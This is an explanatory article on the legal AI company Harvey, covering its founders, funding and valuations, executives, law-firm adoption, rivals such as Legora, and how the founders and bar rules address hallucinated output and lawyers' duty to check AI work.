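# Harvey's leadership: the founders and backers of a legal AI company, and their record on reliability

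## Who founded, leads and funds Harvey

Harvey is a San Francisco company that sells artificial intelligence software to law firms, corporate legal departments and other professional services firms. Winston Weinberg, a lawyer, and Gabe Pereyra, an AI researcher, founded it in 2022. Weinberg is chief executive and Pereyra is president. They named it loosely after Harvey Specter, the lawyer in the television series *Suits*.

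SiliconANGLE's *Harvey raises $550M more to develop AI tools for legal teams* (2026) describes the product as a cloud platform that law firms use to automate manual work for their attorneys. A lawyer can ask it a question in ordinary language, have it draft a contract, or load thousands of documents and get back a table of their dates, parties and clauses. In mid-2025 Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, listed four parts: Assistant for questions and drafting, Vault for large sets of documents, Knowledge for legal and regulatory research, and Workflows for routine tasks that a firm sets up once and then repeats. Harvey has since put more emphasis on agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as file search and document editing. Harvey sells to large law firms and large companies. In Pioneers of AI's podcast interview *How Harvey is reinventing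 legal work with AI*, Pereyra said that the company stays out of consumer work and does not itself give legal advice.

The underlying technology is large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text that produce text in reply to instructions. OpenAI's GPT series is the best known. These models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that their output presents a falsehood as fact or cites a real source for a point that is not in it. The usual defence is grounding, which ties an answer to retrieved documents so that a reader can check each claim against a source. Grounding makes errors easier to catch, but an answer can still misrepresent the retrieved documents. This matters more in law than in most trades because of professional responsibility, the binding duties of lawyers, which include competence, confidentiality, supervision and candour to courts. A lawyer who files an invented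 case is responsible for it even if software produced it.

### The founders and their 2022 test

Weinberg earned his law degree at the University of Southern California, then worked on securities and antitrust litigation at O'Melveny & Myers, a large Los Angeles firm. *Legal AI startup Harvey lands fresh $300 million in Sequoia-led round* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he was still a first-year associate when he and Pereyra started Harvey. He had therefore practiced for about a year. Pereyra studied computer science at the same university and worked as a research scientist at DeepMind, Google Brain and Meta, where he was on the language model team. The two were roommates. Pereyra has said that a company like Harvey needs one founder from law and one from AI.

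In early 2022 Pereyra showed Weinberg GPT-3, an OpenAI model that was by then publicly available, and Weinberg showed Pereyra how he did his legal work. Contrary Research gives the most detailed account of the test they ran next. They took 100 landlord-tenant questions from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people ask about their legal problems. They then wrote chain-of-thought prompts, which lead a model through the steps of an argument before it answers, and used them to have GPT-3 answer the questions. They gave the answers to three landlord-tenant attorneys without mentioning AI and asked whether each could go to a client unedited. The attorneys approved 86 of the 100.

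Accounts of the test differ on details. OpenAI's *Harvey*, a customer story, quotes Weinberg on the figure of 86 but does not explain how the three attorneys' votes were combined. Farnam Street's *Winston Weinberg*, the notes to a podcast interview, reports that all three said yes on those 86 questions, which is a stricter standard than a majority. Pereyra told Pioneers of AI that the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and that the share was "something like 80, 85%". Perhaps he was confusing two tests, because the founders got access to GPT-4 only after they sent their test to OpenAI, so that test cannot have included it.

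The result was striking for early 2022. A general-purpose model, with prompts that a lawyer had helped to write, produced 86 answers out of 100 that practising attorneys were willing to send out under their own names. But the test had no comparison group, and the 86 is hard to judge without knowing how many of 100 answers by junior associates the same attorneys would have approved. Every question came from one area of law, and tenants' questions on Reddit are very different from the mergers and antitrust cases that Harvey's customers handle. With only 100 questions, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 78 to 91 percent. Attorneys could also be willing to send an answer without having checked every statement in it, so they could have missed a fluent hallucination. The accounts do not describe what was wrong with the 14 answers that failed.

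Weinberg pitched the result in a cold email to Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, because a lawyer would be able to judge the answers. Kwon replied that he had had no idea the models were this good at legal work, Weinberg recalled in Sequoia Capital's *How AI Breakout Harvey is Transforming Legal Services, with CEO Winston Weinberg*. The founders met OpenAI's top executives on 4 July 2022, and the OpenAI Startup Fund, OpenAI's venture fund for young AI companies, invested soon after. Goldman calls this the fund's first investment, while Contrary Research says only that Harvey was among the first.

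The public heard about Harvey on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the legal technology journalist Bob Ambrogi and others reported a $5 million seed round led by OpenAI's fund. By then Harvey also had early access to GPT-4, which few competitors could get. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Harvey*, Harvey became the first company to build on the model in 2022, before OpenAI released it to the public in March 2023. Sequoia was announcing its own investment in Harvey, so its claim that Harvey was first deserves some caution, but the head start of several months fits the other accounts.

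### Ten rounds of funding

Harvey raised money ten times between November 2022 and September 2026. When it raised its second round, in April 2023, customers could still get the product only by invitation, as LawSites' *Harvey AI Raises $21M in a Series A Round Led by Sequoia* (2023) noted.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 (seed) | $5 million | OpenAI Startup Fund | not announced |
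| April 2023 (Series A) | $21 million | Sequoia Capital | not announced |
| December 2023 (Series B) | $80 million | Elad Gil, Kleiner Perkins | $715 million |
| July 2024 (Series C) | $100 million | GV | $1.5 billion |
| February 2025 (Series D) | $300 million | Sequoia Capital | $3 billion |
| June 2025 (Series E) | $300 million | Kleiner Perkins, Coatue | $5 billion |
| October 2025 (Series E extension) | €50 million ($59 million) | EQT | not announced |
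| December 2025 (Series F) | $160 million | Andreessen Horowitz | $8 billion |
| March 2026 | $200 million | GIC, Sequoia Capital | $11 billion |
| September 2026 | $550 million | Diffusion, Lightspeed Venture Partners | $15.5 billion |

Harvey's valuation, the price for the whole company implied by what investors paid for their shares, rose about 22-fold in the 33 months after the Series B. The amounts raised add up to nearly $1.8 billion, which is consistent with the total of more than $1.5 billion that Ambrogi gives in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (2026). Cooley, the law firm that advised on three of the middle rounds, gives the same amounts for them in *Harvey Announces $300 Million Series E* (2025).

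Harvey (2026) announced its latest valuation, $15.5 billion, in September. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on the deal and is also a Harvey customer, gives the same figure. Stanciuc (2026), in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*, reports $15.6 billion. The company and its lawyers are better sources for the figure, and the difference is under one percent.

Sequoia led or co-led three of the rounds and Kleiner Perkins two, so on several occasions a firm that already owned Harvey shares helped set their price. A high price in such a round also raises the paper value of the leader's earlier holding. In the September 2026 round, Lightspeed was a new investor. Diffusion was a new firm, but Stanciuc reports that its co-founder Kris Fredrickson had backed Harvey for years, previously through Coatue. These ties don't make the valuations wrong, but they do make them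 weaker evidence of outside opinion than ten separate judgements by strangers would be. The valuations are also no evidence of how accurate the software is.

REV, the venture arm of RELX, invested in Harvey's February and June 2025 funding rounds. RELX also owns LexisNexis, which became Harvey's legal research partner in June 2025.

### How far Harvey is still "OpenAI-backed"

Press coverage often calls Harvey "OpenAI-backed", which is historically correct. After leading the seed round, the OpenAI Startup Fund took part in the Series B, according to Wachtell Lipton's *Harvey in its Series B financing*. It also invested in the Series D, as the founders announced in *Harvey Raises $300M Series D Led by Sequoia* (Weinberg and Pereyra, 2025). Its last documented investment was in the Series E of June 2025. *Harvey Raises $300M Series E Co-led by Kleiner Perkins and Coatue* (Weinberg and Pereyra,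 2025) lists it among the participants.

The fund is missing from the investor lists published after that, including Harvey's (2025) December list of new and returning investors and the lists of March and September 2026. These lists cover only the investors who put money into a given round, though, and a shareholder who doesn't invest in a round still owns its shares. Two documents suggest that the fund kept its stake. Bloomberg Law's *EQT Invests in Legal Startup Harvey to Fuel International Growth* (2025) counted it among Harvey's backers in October 2025. Harvey (2026) did the same in March 2026, in the standard company description at the end of its funding announcement.

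That is the most recent dated evidence that the fund holds a stake. Companies do not always update such descriptions, and the December 2025 round came with Harvey's first tender offer, which allowed existing holders to sell shares. No sale by the fund is publicly known. As of December 2026, the fund probably still owns a stake of unknown size, diluted by later rounds.

OpenAI has also been Harvey's supplier, which mattered more than the money in the first years. It gave Harvey early access to GPT-4, and the two companies built a custom model for case law research. They started with Delaware decisions, then extended the work to all US case law, adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Pereyra said at the time that OpenAI was the only partner Harvey trusted with such a project. Weinberg said OpenAI would send over a new model that did better on OpenAI's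 own benchmarks, and Harvey would sometimes reply that it did no better on legal work.

That dependence has since lessened. Contrary Research dates the change to May 2025, when Harvey announced that it would also offer models from Anthropic and Google. Goldman had already listed Anthropic, Mistral and xAI among Harvey's suppliers that February, so the shift probably began before customers could choose between models. In August 2026 Harvey introduced Tenet, a legal model it developed from Kimi K3, which was made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

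By then the founders were also describing OpenAI as a rival. "Our largest competitor is by far, indirectly, OpenAI," Weinberg told Business Insider in October 2025, in an interview that Briefly's *Harvey's founders say OpenAI is 'indirectly' its biggest competitor* excerpts. He argued that a law firm can buy a general-purpose assistant from OpenAI, so Harvey has to be worth much more than that assistant. Commenting on the interview, the legal news site Above the Law noted that Harvey runs on OpenAI's infrastructure and has OpenAI as a financial backer, while the founders now see it as both a partner and an indirect competitor. OpenAI is probably still a shareholder, but the label "OpenAI-backed" is a poor guide to where Harvey's new money comes from or which models its customers use.

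### Executives and directors

Weinberg and Pereyra started with no management experience and now run a company of several hundred people, more than a fifth of them lawyers, according to LawNext's *From Roommates to Billionaires* (2026). Pat Grady, the partner behind Sequoia's investment in Harvey, told Goldman that he had seen Weinberg transform how he operates and builds teams. As an investor, Grady has good reason to praise Weinberg, but the hiring around the founders does follow the usual pattern of a company preparing to get much bigger.

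Katie Burke runs operations. John Haddock, the chief business officer, joined in May 2025 after a decade at the payments company Stripe. Steve Zad became chief revenue officer in August 2026 and works with Haddock on sales worldwide. Harvey (2026) credits Zad with helping the data security company Rubrik grow from $50 million to $1.5 billion in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its active subscriptions. The same announcement lists Anique Drumright as chief product officer, Rachel Hepworth as head of marketing and Brooks Evans as head of information security, all hired in 2026. Kleiner Perkins' *Inside Harvey with KP Fellows* (2025) names Siva Gurumurthy as chief technology officer.

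Keith Enright, Harvey's chief strategy officer, has the job there that bears most directly on lawyers' duties. He joined in April 2026 from the law firm Gibson Dunn, where he co-chaired the artificial intelligence practice, and was earlier Google's chief privacy officer. Harvey put him in charge of its dealings with the judges, bar associations, legal educators and policymakers who decide what a lawyer may do with AI (Harvey, 2026). He also oversees the hiring of leaders for new markets such as banking and private equity. His work with regulators could conflict with his role in Harvey's expansion.

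On the published record, Drumright is the second person to hold the title of chief product officer at Harvey, though some descriptions call her the first. According to press reports in July 2023, Gordon Moodie, a corporate partner at the New York law firm Wachtell Lipton, was leaving to take the same title at Harvey. Harvey's August 2026 announcement gives Drumright's title without the word "first" and does not mention Moodie. Moodie, a deal lawyer, may have held the title at a small start-up without running a product department as Drumright does, but this is a guess.

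Less is public about the board of directors, which can hire and dismiss the chief executive. The only outside director identified in a source is Ilya Fushman, a partner at Kleiner Perkins, who appears in The Org's undated profile *Ilya Fushman*. Harvey's company page lists its founders and main investors but no directors, and its March 2026 funding announcement doesn't mention any either. Founders and lead investors commonly hold board seats at companies of this kind, so Weinberg, Pereyra and someone from Sequoia may well be members. As of December 2026, no public source confirms this, or that Fushman is still a member.

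Harvey set up a separate advisory board in March 2026 and publishes its members' names. The Global Legal Post's *HSBC, Bridgewater, NBCUniversal legal heads join Harvey’s in-house advisory board* lists senior lawyers from those three companies and from Koch, MongoDB and Dentsu, who advise Harvey on its products and on the future of the legal industry. Several of these advisers run legal departments that buy the software, but they do not have a director's vote.

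## How lawyers have taken up Harvey

### The first trials

Harvey's first large customer was Allen & Overy, an international law firm that later merged to become A&O Shearman. David Wakeling, who ran its innovation team in London, saw a demonstration in the autumn of 2022, and the firm began a trial that November. By the end of the trial, about 3,500 of its lawyers had asked Harvey around 40,000 questions in their daily client work, according to the firm's *A&O announces exclusive launch partnership with Harvey* (2023). The firm announced in February 2023 that it would adopt the software across 43 offices.

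Those totals come to about 11 queries per lawyer over roughly three months, or about one a week, which is how people use a tool they are trying out. The announcement called Harvey a game-changer but gave no error rate or estimate of time saved, and said that a lawyer must carefully review the output. Wakeling was blunter in ABA Journal's *Law firms moving quickly on AI weigh benefits with risks and unknowns*, saying that from the most junior lawyer to the most senior, "you have to validate the output or you could embarrass yourself."

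Most firms were more hesitant. In April 2023 Thomson Reuters surveyed mid-sized and large firms and found that 60% of respondents had no current plans to use generative AI, while 3% were using it. Reed Smith planned to try Harvey that summer, but its chief innovation officer, David Cunningham, told ABA Journal that the products on the market were still immature.

The New York firm Paul, Weiss started testing Harvey in January 2023 and became a customer later that year. Gina Lynch, its chief knowledge and innovation officer, said in 2024 that the firm was not using hard metrics such as hours saved because lawyers had to review the output carefully, and the time this took made any gain difficult to measure. If Harvey drafts a memo in two minutes and an associate spends an hour checking it, the time saved can't be calculated because nobody observed how long the associate would have taken without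 Harvey.

Paul, Weiss kept the software anyway and became the main design partner for Workflow Builder, a Harvey tool that firms use to build their own automated routines (Paul, Weiss, 2025). A&O Shearman goes further, developing agents with Harvey for work such as antitrust filings and loan review and selling them to clients and other law firms, according to Legal IT Insider's *A&O Shearman partners with Harvey to launch practice-based workflow tools*. Both firms know the product well, but they also have a stake in its reputation.

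### Customers and revenue

Harvey has since grown very fast, according to figures that nearly all come from the company. More than 330 organisations used it in June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Harvey raises $300M in funding for its legal AI assistant* (2025). It had 1,300 customers in March 2026 and more than 3,000 that September. Annual recurring revenue was about $190 million for 2025. Harvey says it added more than $100 million in the second quarter of 2026, and in September Weinberg put the total above $400 million, as Ambrogi reported.

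The $190 million is Harvey's recurring revenue at the end of 2025, though it is sometimes reported as revenue for the year. A subscription that starts in November counts in full towards recurring revenue but brings in only two months of income that year. Because Harvey was growing so quickly, it must have earned less than $190 million during 2025.

Annual revenue of $400 million from 3,000 customers averages about $133,000 each. The typical customer probably pays less, because a few firms with thousands of licences raise the average. Stanciuc reports that revenue roughly doubled between March and September, which would put the March figure near $200 million, or about $154,000 per customer. So the average has fallen, and the newer customers are probably smaller.

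Investors valued Harvey at $15.5 billion, about 39 times its recurring revenue. Stanciuc calls that expensive by normal software standards, though less unusual in the current AI market. In March, Harvey's $11 billion valuation was about 55 times its recurring revenue. The valuation has therefore risen more slowly than revenue, but investors are still assuming years of further growth.

Harvey also says that 80% of the Am Law 100, the 100 US law firms with the highest revenue, use its software. It does not define "use" in the announcement, which could mean a licence for every lawyer or a pilot in one department. Blake (2026) reports in *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* that 56% of surveyed firms with 150 or more lawyers have fully implemented generative AI from any supplier across several practice areas, up from 23% a year earlier. The Am Law 100 are bigger than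 most firms in that group, so the two percentages can't be compared directly, but some of the firms Harvey counts probably give its software to only part of their staff.

None of these numbers measures what lawyers do with the product. A firm pays for a licence whether or not anyone logs in. A firm with 4,000 people and a legal department with ten each count as one customer. In May 2026 Harvey reported more than 100,000 lawyers at 1,500 organisations, an average of about 67 each, so most deployments must be far smaller than Allen & Overy's. Recurring revenue shows what customers have agreed to pay, regardless of how much correction the answers need. Harvey concedes part of this in its advice to law firm leaders, writing that a firm can have hundreds of active users and thousands of prompts a week without knowing where the software creates value.

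### How much lawyers use it

In *Harvey's strategic evolution*, an April 2026 essay from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins wrote that firms reportedly hold many licences but that actual use "apparently remains relatively low". They suspect that the reason goes deeper than dislike of technology. Many junior and mid-level lawyers see their value in reading and reproducing technical legal material. These lawyers resist the tool whether or not it makes mistakes, because they don't trust it if it does and it threatens their jobs if it doesn't.

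The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for low use is thin. Roberts and Wilkins say that neither of them has tried Harvey. They rely on an analysis by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which described Harvey as "there and available" at major firms but "not heavily used yet". The quotations probably come from Andrusko (2025), in *Law & Order*, published that September. Andreessen Horowitz led a Harvey funding round three months later, so it was not hostile to the company. But the observation is now more than a year old, and Harvey has several times as many customers as it did then. The update that Roberts and Wilkins added in May 2026 covers new customers and competitors but has no new data on how often lawyers use the product.

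The research firm RSGI got very different figures when it interviewed Harvey customers. Participants said that lawyers used 92% of their licences each month, and 68% saw value within three months, according to Legal IT Insider's *RSGI releases first-of-its-kind study into the value and adoption* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *The Impact of Legal AI* adds that all the law firms said their lawyers would be upset or disappointed to lose Harvey. Foley Hoag, a US firm, gives a stricter measure in a customer story published by Harvey, saying that more than three-quarters of its lawyers and staff use the software every week.

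Monthly use is a low bar, since someone who asks one question in four weeks counts. The RSGI work is also not an independent audit. It covers only organisations that had already bought Harvey, and a summary on Harvey's website refers to the findings as "our data".

The Harvard essay and the RSGI study can both be right, because nearly everyone with a licence may open Harvey in a given month while only a minority depends on it. Roberts and Wilkins themselves suspect a split of this kind. They cite company data showing that 75 to 85% of users who had taken up four or more Harvey products were active daily. That range doesn't represent users in general, because people who adopt that many products are especially keen.

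In the first RSGI study, power users also saved more time, an estimated average of 34.1 hours a month compared with 14.5 for standard users. Harvey reports that in the 2026 edition, power users at law firms saved 11 hours a week, or about 48 hours a month. These figures are mostly customers' own estimates, and participants told RSGI that time savings were hard to measure definitively.

Harvey has published its own estimate that the average user saves 13 to 25 hours a month. It assigned a number of minutes saved to each query and multiplied by how often people used the product, so the estimate rises with usage even if the extra queries produce nothing a lawyer can use. The estimate also depends on whether the assumed minutes allow enough time for checking the answers, which is the problem Paul, Weiss ran into.

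Even if Harvey saves lawyers time, they may not work shorter days or send lower bills. *Legal AI is embedding fast*, an article on the RSGI findings, notes that lawyers were not working fewer hours and had moved the time saved to strategy and contact with clients. In the same study, 80% of firms said they could deliver work faster when they used Harvey on a matter, and 93% said it cut time spent on work they can't bill for. Cutting unbillable work may be one reason firms that charge by the hour want the software.

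### Real value or competitive pressure

The best argument that Harvey's growth reflects real value is that customers who have used the product have bought more of it. Ashurst, an international firm, announced that it was giving access to its more than 4,000 lawyers and business staff after a pilot with more than 525 users and over 4,000 queries. Slaughter and May, one of London's most prestigious firms, rolled Harvey out across the firm in April 2026. Harvey has also published remarks by the chief operating officer of Blank Rome, a US firm, who said that research that took an associate 18 hours now takes four. Stanciuc argues that law firms are unlikely to keep paying for software they don't use.

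That point will be stronger in a year or two. At least 1,700 of Harvey's 3,000 customers, more than half, signed up after March 2026. If they have contracts of a year or longer, most of them have not yet had to decide whether to renew. The software is also cheap compared with a lawyer's time. Harvey's September recurring revenue comes to about $4,000 for each of the 100,000 lawyers it reported in May, and less if the number of users has grown since. A large firm can recover that from a few billable hours, so a modest benefit would justify the purchase, but the firm could also afford to leave many licences unused.

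Other evidence points to pressure from outside. An anonymous innovation director at a large law firm said in Asplund's *Director of Innovation at large law firm on why firms adopt Harvey* that firms choose Harvey over its rival Legora mainly because of brand recognition and because clients ask for it by name, not because it is the better product. This is one person's view, but it fits a remark that Roberts and Wilkins quote from Marc Andrusko of Andreessen Horowitz, "Nobody gets fired for buying Harvey." A consultant quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Big Law’s Innovation Leaders Have Never Been More Overwhelmed* described the people who choose the software as "desperate to keep up".

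Harvey also spends money on publicity. It hired Gabriel Macht, the actor who played Harvey Specter, in February 2026 and has sponsorship deals with the football clubs Paris Saint-Germain and Fulham, according to LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026). Legora responded with deals with the actor Jude Law and the New York Yankees. Such campaigns make a company's name familiar to the clients who then ask their law firms about it.

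Above the Law's *Nobody’s Bothering To Figure Out What AI Is Worth* concluded from a 2025 Thomson Reuters survey that hardly any firms track what generative AI does for them. But a lawyer at the Swiss bank UBS, which uses Harvey among other tools, told Law360 that the bank required a return of at least 140% within a year before approving projects. That figure does not measure what Harvey actually returned.

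Client pressure and real value can overlap. A client may insist on AI because it expects faster or cheaper work, and the same UBS lawyer wanted to spend less on outside law firms. Most likely, Harvey is useful enough for firms to keep, and fear of falling behind explains much of how quickly they bought it. Renewal rates would be the best check, but Harvey gave none when it announced its September funding.

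### Legora and the AI laboratories

Harvey's closest rival is Legora, a Stockholm company that also sells an AI platform to law firms. Investors valued Legora at $5.6 billion in April 2026, and its recurring revenue has passed $100 million. Harvey is much larger, but investors paid a similar multiple of revenue for both companies that spring. Legora's customers include Linklaters, White & Case and Cleary Gottlieb.

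Many buyers have not chosen between Harvey and Legora, and Roberts and Wilkins found meaningful overlap between the two companies' customer lists. HSBC, for example, is a Legora customer, and its legal head sits on Harvey's advisory board. Addleshaw Goddard, a London-based firm, was using Legora in June 2026 and has also agreed to give Harvey to more than 3,400 people, as reported in Law360's *Addleshaw Goddard, Harvey Partner On Firmwide AI Adoption*. Both companies count a firm that uses both products as a customer, though its lawyers may do most of their work in only one.

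The AI laboratories that supply Harvey's models now also sell directly to lawyers. In April 2026 Freshfields, another leading London firm, signed a multi-year agreement with Anthropic to give 5,700 employees access to its Claude models and to develop legal applications together. Anthropic has since launched Claude for Legal, Microsoft has since launched a Legal Agent for Word, and OpenAI hired Jason Boehmig, a co-founder of the contract software company Ironclad, to lead its legal products, according to Goodman.

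Michael Kennedy, who heads research and development at Addleshaw Goddard, told Goodman in June 2026 that these products make it harder to argue for buying a specialist platform. He still saw value in Harvey and Legora. He said a firm using Claude's legal plug-in has to adapt it to its own kinds of work and sort out where its data is stored, while the specialists handle both. He made a similar case against free software such as MikeOSS, which a former Latham & Watkins lawyer built in two weeks and which reproduces much of what Harvey and Legora do. He thought a demonstration was easy to build, but security, access control and links to a firm's billing systems were not. Kennedy is a customer who could build such tools himself, so his opinion counts for more than a vendor's. However, the laboratories can close some of these gaps, and they have much more money than Harvey.

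Harvey is responding by changing both the models it uses and what it sells. It is developing Tenet, and Stanciuc reports that it also sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it well. It is also experimenting with revenue sharing. A law firm and Harvey build a service together, the firm sells it to clients, and Harvey takes a share of the revenue. A&O Shearman's agents are an early example of a law firm selling what it has built with Harvey. Roberts and Wilkins think revenue sharing could ease the conflict between faster work and hourly billing, but they doubt it will spread beyond a few sophisticated firms.

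## What the founders say about errors and lawyers' duties

Harvey has said from the start that lawyers must supervise its software. When the company announced its first funding in November 2022, TechCrunch's *Harvey, which uses AI to answer legal questions, lands cash from OpenAI* reported that the test version carried a disclaimer saying that Harvey was not meant to give legal advice to non-lawyers and that licensed attorneys should supervise its use. The founders still hold that view, but their explanation of how Harvey keeps errors down has changed, and by 2026 Pereyra was writing that no supervisor can follow everything an agent does.

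### Whether hallucination can be eliminated

Pereyra's answer is no, though he put more faith in training in early 2023 than he does now. That February he told Wired by email that Harvey fine-tuned its systems on "massive legal datasets", which "greatly reduces hallucinations compared to existing systems". Fine-tuning is a form of post-training, which means training an existing model further to make it better at particular work. Simple Justice's *Hallucination* (2023), a sceptical blog post that quotes the email, objects that AI companies were building error-prone systems and then promising other systems to catch the errors. It also reports that David Wakeling of Allen & Overy admitted Harvey had got things wrong.

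In his 2025 interview with Pioneers of AI, Pereyra said of errors that however good the models get, "you never drive that to zero". In a Reddit Q&A that December, which LawSites (2025) covered, he called it a misconception that legal AI must be free of hallucinations to be useful. By then he described fine-tuning as one of several techniques, alongside retrieval, in-text citations and agents.

Pereyra sounded more confident in January 2026, in the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Harvey’s Gabe Pereyra on the Future of Legal AI*. He said hallucinations had not been "a blocker" over the past year and the industry had "largely solved that trust problem". This is a claim about what lawyers will accept when a person checks the work. In the same interview, he said that models still make logical mistakes in ways people don't expect. He expects the rate of hallucination to keep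 falling, but none of these statements includes a figure for it.

Weinberg has been less explicit about whether errors can reach zero. When Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital asked him in a 2025 interview whether hallucinations were simply a bug in law, he replied that litigation is creative work, that accuracy still matters more, and that there are many ways to improve it. In the same interview, he rejected an idea close to the one in Pereyra's 2023 email. He said many people had believed that a model trained on every legal document could practise law, and compared this to reading all the textbooks in law school and expecting to know the job.

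In an unsigned September 2026 announcement, Harvey set a stricter standard than either founder has, writing that the long tasks its agents now perform leave "no room for errors that surface only after the work is delivered" (Harvey, 2026). If Pereyra is right that the error rate never reaches zero, someone has to catch every remaining error before delivery to meet that standard.

### Harvey's remedies

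The oldest remedy for errors is grounding, which links each claim to its source. Weinberg told Sequoia that Harvey put resources into line-by-line citation from the first day. A lawyer who opens the links can catch an invented case or a misquotation, but links don't help with omissions. A memo on a merger can have a correct link for every sentence and still leave out a contract that the other side can cancel after the sale.

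Licensed databases supply law that a model would otherwise lack. Pereyra explained in January 2026, in simplified terms, that a model without access to data may lack important information and still produce a confident, wrong answer. Both founders have confirmed the 2025 agreement with LexisNexis, whose parent company is also an investor in Harvey. In the Pioneers of AI interview, Pereyra named LexisNexis and the publisher Wolters Kluwer as data partners. On Reddit, Weinberg called Lexis "an insanely trusted data source" and described tools that combine its data with Harvey's drafting to produce motions to dismiss and motions for summary judgment. He said Harvey still had to "nail" these.

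Harvey's software decides which searches to run and what to look for next, so it can search badly even when the database is good. Pereyra's examples of remaining errors were pulling the wrong case and summarising a case incorrectly.

Lawyers on Harvey's product staff address a different failure, in which the model has the right documents but does the task the wrong way. Pereyra said in January 2026 that the first was his brother and that Harvey had since hired about 20 more. Weinberg gave the example of preparing disclosure schedules, the lists of exceptions that accompany a merger agreement. Nobody has published the steps for this task, so Harvey hires people who have done it and builds software around the steps they describe. Weinberg told Fortune (2025) in February of that year that these lawyers were "literally telling our engineers" how to create each document. Pereyra says they can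 now predict the models' reasoning errors almost perfectly, but they work with the software for a living, and most customers have much less practice with it.

Agents can also drift from a lawyer's instructions during tasks that last hours or days. On 9 September 2026 Harvey announced that it had bought Guardrails AI, a San Francisco company whose open-source software helps developers find where agents stray from intended behaviour. Guardrails also built Snowglobe, a simulator that tests agents with artificial users to find failures before real users do. Weinberg said in the announcement that every firm asks how Harvey knows what an agent will do, and that Harvey would put Guardrails' know-how "underneath every agent we ship".

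The Guardrails team was just starting work at Harvey at the time of the announcement, which includes no measured drop in errors. Simulation should be good at exposing erratic behaviour, but it will probably be worse at catching a plausible misreading of a clause unless a lawyer has already given the system the correct reading.

### Who has to check the output

Weinberg said in the Sequoia interview that imperfect software could succeed at large law firms because several lawyers review each draft. A junior associate writes it, and a second-year lawyer reviews it, then perhaps a fifth-year, then a partner. He concluded that software for law firms can have a lower "minimal viable quality" than software for a company's in-house team. For in-house teams, he preferred to sell tools for single tasks, which can reach higher accuracy.

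This made sense for Harvey's first customers but fits its current ones less well. Harvey now sells to many corporate legal departments. It also sells to law firms of any size, as Pereyra said in January 2026, and a firm with five lawyers does not have three layers of review.

Pereyra also compares the software to an associate whose work a partner would never send out unchecked. He makes an exception for simple non-disclosure agreements, which he thinks software will produce within a couple of years without needing human review. Harvey already has internal systems that negotiate its own non-disclosure agreements. He does not expect lawyers to be able to trust AI to handle antitrust litigation or a complex acquisition from start to finish, even within a decade.

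Agents make checking harder. Weinberg said in June 2026 that single outputs were growing to 100 pages or more, according to Sourcery's *$11B Harvey Hits $300M ARR & 13 Trillion Tokens*. In *Long Horizon Agents and Ethical Walls*, a signed post from March, Pereyra (2026) wrote that supervising lawyers "see the output, not the process" and can't review every source an agent opens or every step in its reasoning.

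When Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark, a public set of test tasks, on 6 May 2026, Pereyra and two colleagues argued that firms could use testing to decide where to concentrate their attention. In *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) wrote that results for each practice area would show where firms can hand work to agents and where it should "remain heavily human-in-the-loop", with a person closely involved throughout.

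The same post argues that a report identifying eight of the ten risks in a deal is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the economics of the deal. In January, Pereyra had said that for his own writing, a draft that is 60 to 80% right is "incredibly valuable". Both claims can be true, because a draft saves writing time, but the reviewer of a deal report still has to find the two missing risks, which may mean reading many of the original documents.

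### What the bar requires

The main national guidance for US lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. It applies the ABA's model rules of conduct to generative AI. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules, but most states base theirs on the ABA's.

Under the opinion, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what a particular tool can and cannot do, and must check its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Before filing anything in court, the lawyer must review both the citations and the analysis, and correct misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments and any failure to cite controlling authority. This means checking that each cited case exists and supports the point, and that no more important case is missing.

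The opinion is more flexible about bulk work. A lawyer who uses a tool to summarize many long contracts may not have to reread them all if the lawyer has checked its summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate. Pereyra described a similar approach in September 2025 on the podcast of 3 Geeks and a Law Blog (2025). He said that a senior associate learns which parts of a junior's work to check and samples those, and that frequent users of AI develop the same sense of where it goes wrong. Sampling is reasonable for a thousand leases, but a lawyer can't check a court brief that way.

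Under Opinion 512, a tool built for legal work may need less checking than a general one, especially when the lawyer has good experience with it. Thomson Reuters' *Hallucinations Report 2026* (2026) also argues that professional tools "can help reduce hallucination risk", though Thomson Reuters sells a competing product. Opinion 512 still makes the lawyer fully responsible for the work, whatever level of review they choose. These duties come with a licence to practise law, which a software company does not have, so a lawyer cannot transfer them by buying a specialist tool, just as they cannot by hiring a well-qualified associate.

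The English High Court has taken a similar position. In a 2025 ruling on fake authorities, cited in Hausfeld's *AI for Legal Professionals*, the court warned lawyers that coherent and plausible AI responses "may turn out to be entirely incorrect".

### Who bears the cost of errors

If Harvey relies on lawyers to catch errors, its customers pay for the software, the checking and any errors the lawyers miss. Courts do penalise lawyers for such errors. Fortune (2026) reports that a federal judge in Oregon sanctioned two lawyers $110,000 over a filing with 23 fabricated citations. Opinion 512 lets lawyers who bill by the hour charge for time spent reviewing an AI draft, so clients can end up paying part of the cost.

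Pereyra comes closest to a reply when he argues that firms already pay for review, since partners check associates' work. He said in January 2026 that reviewing takes "exponentially less effort" than writing from scratch. He thinks it hardly matters whether a model or a person makes a mistake, because the firm's procedures must stop both kinds.

Weinberg's own figures weaken this reply. He told Sequoia that evaluating junior people's work is "incredibly expensive" and may account for 20 to 30% of revenue at professional services firms. An associate has also read the cases, can answer questions about them and has a career at stake. A partner can rely on that when deciding how closely to check an associate's draft, but has no such assurance with a model's. The reply is stronger for a large firm, where a partner would have reviewed the draft anyway, than for a small legal department, where the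 lawyer who used to write the document now has to check the software's version alone.

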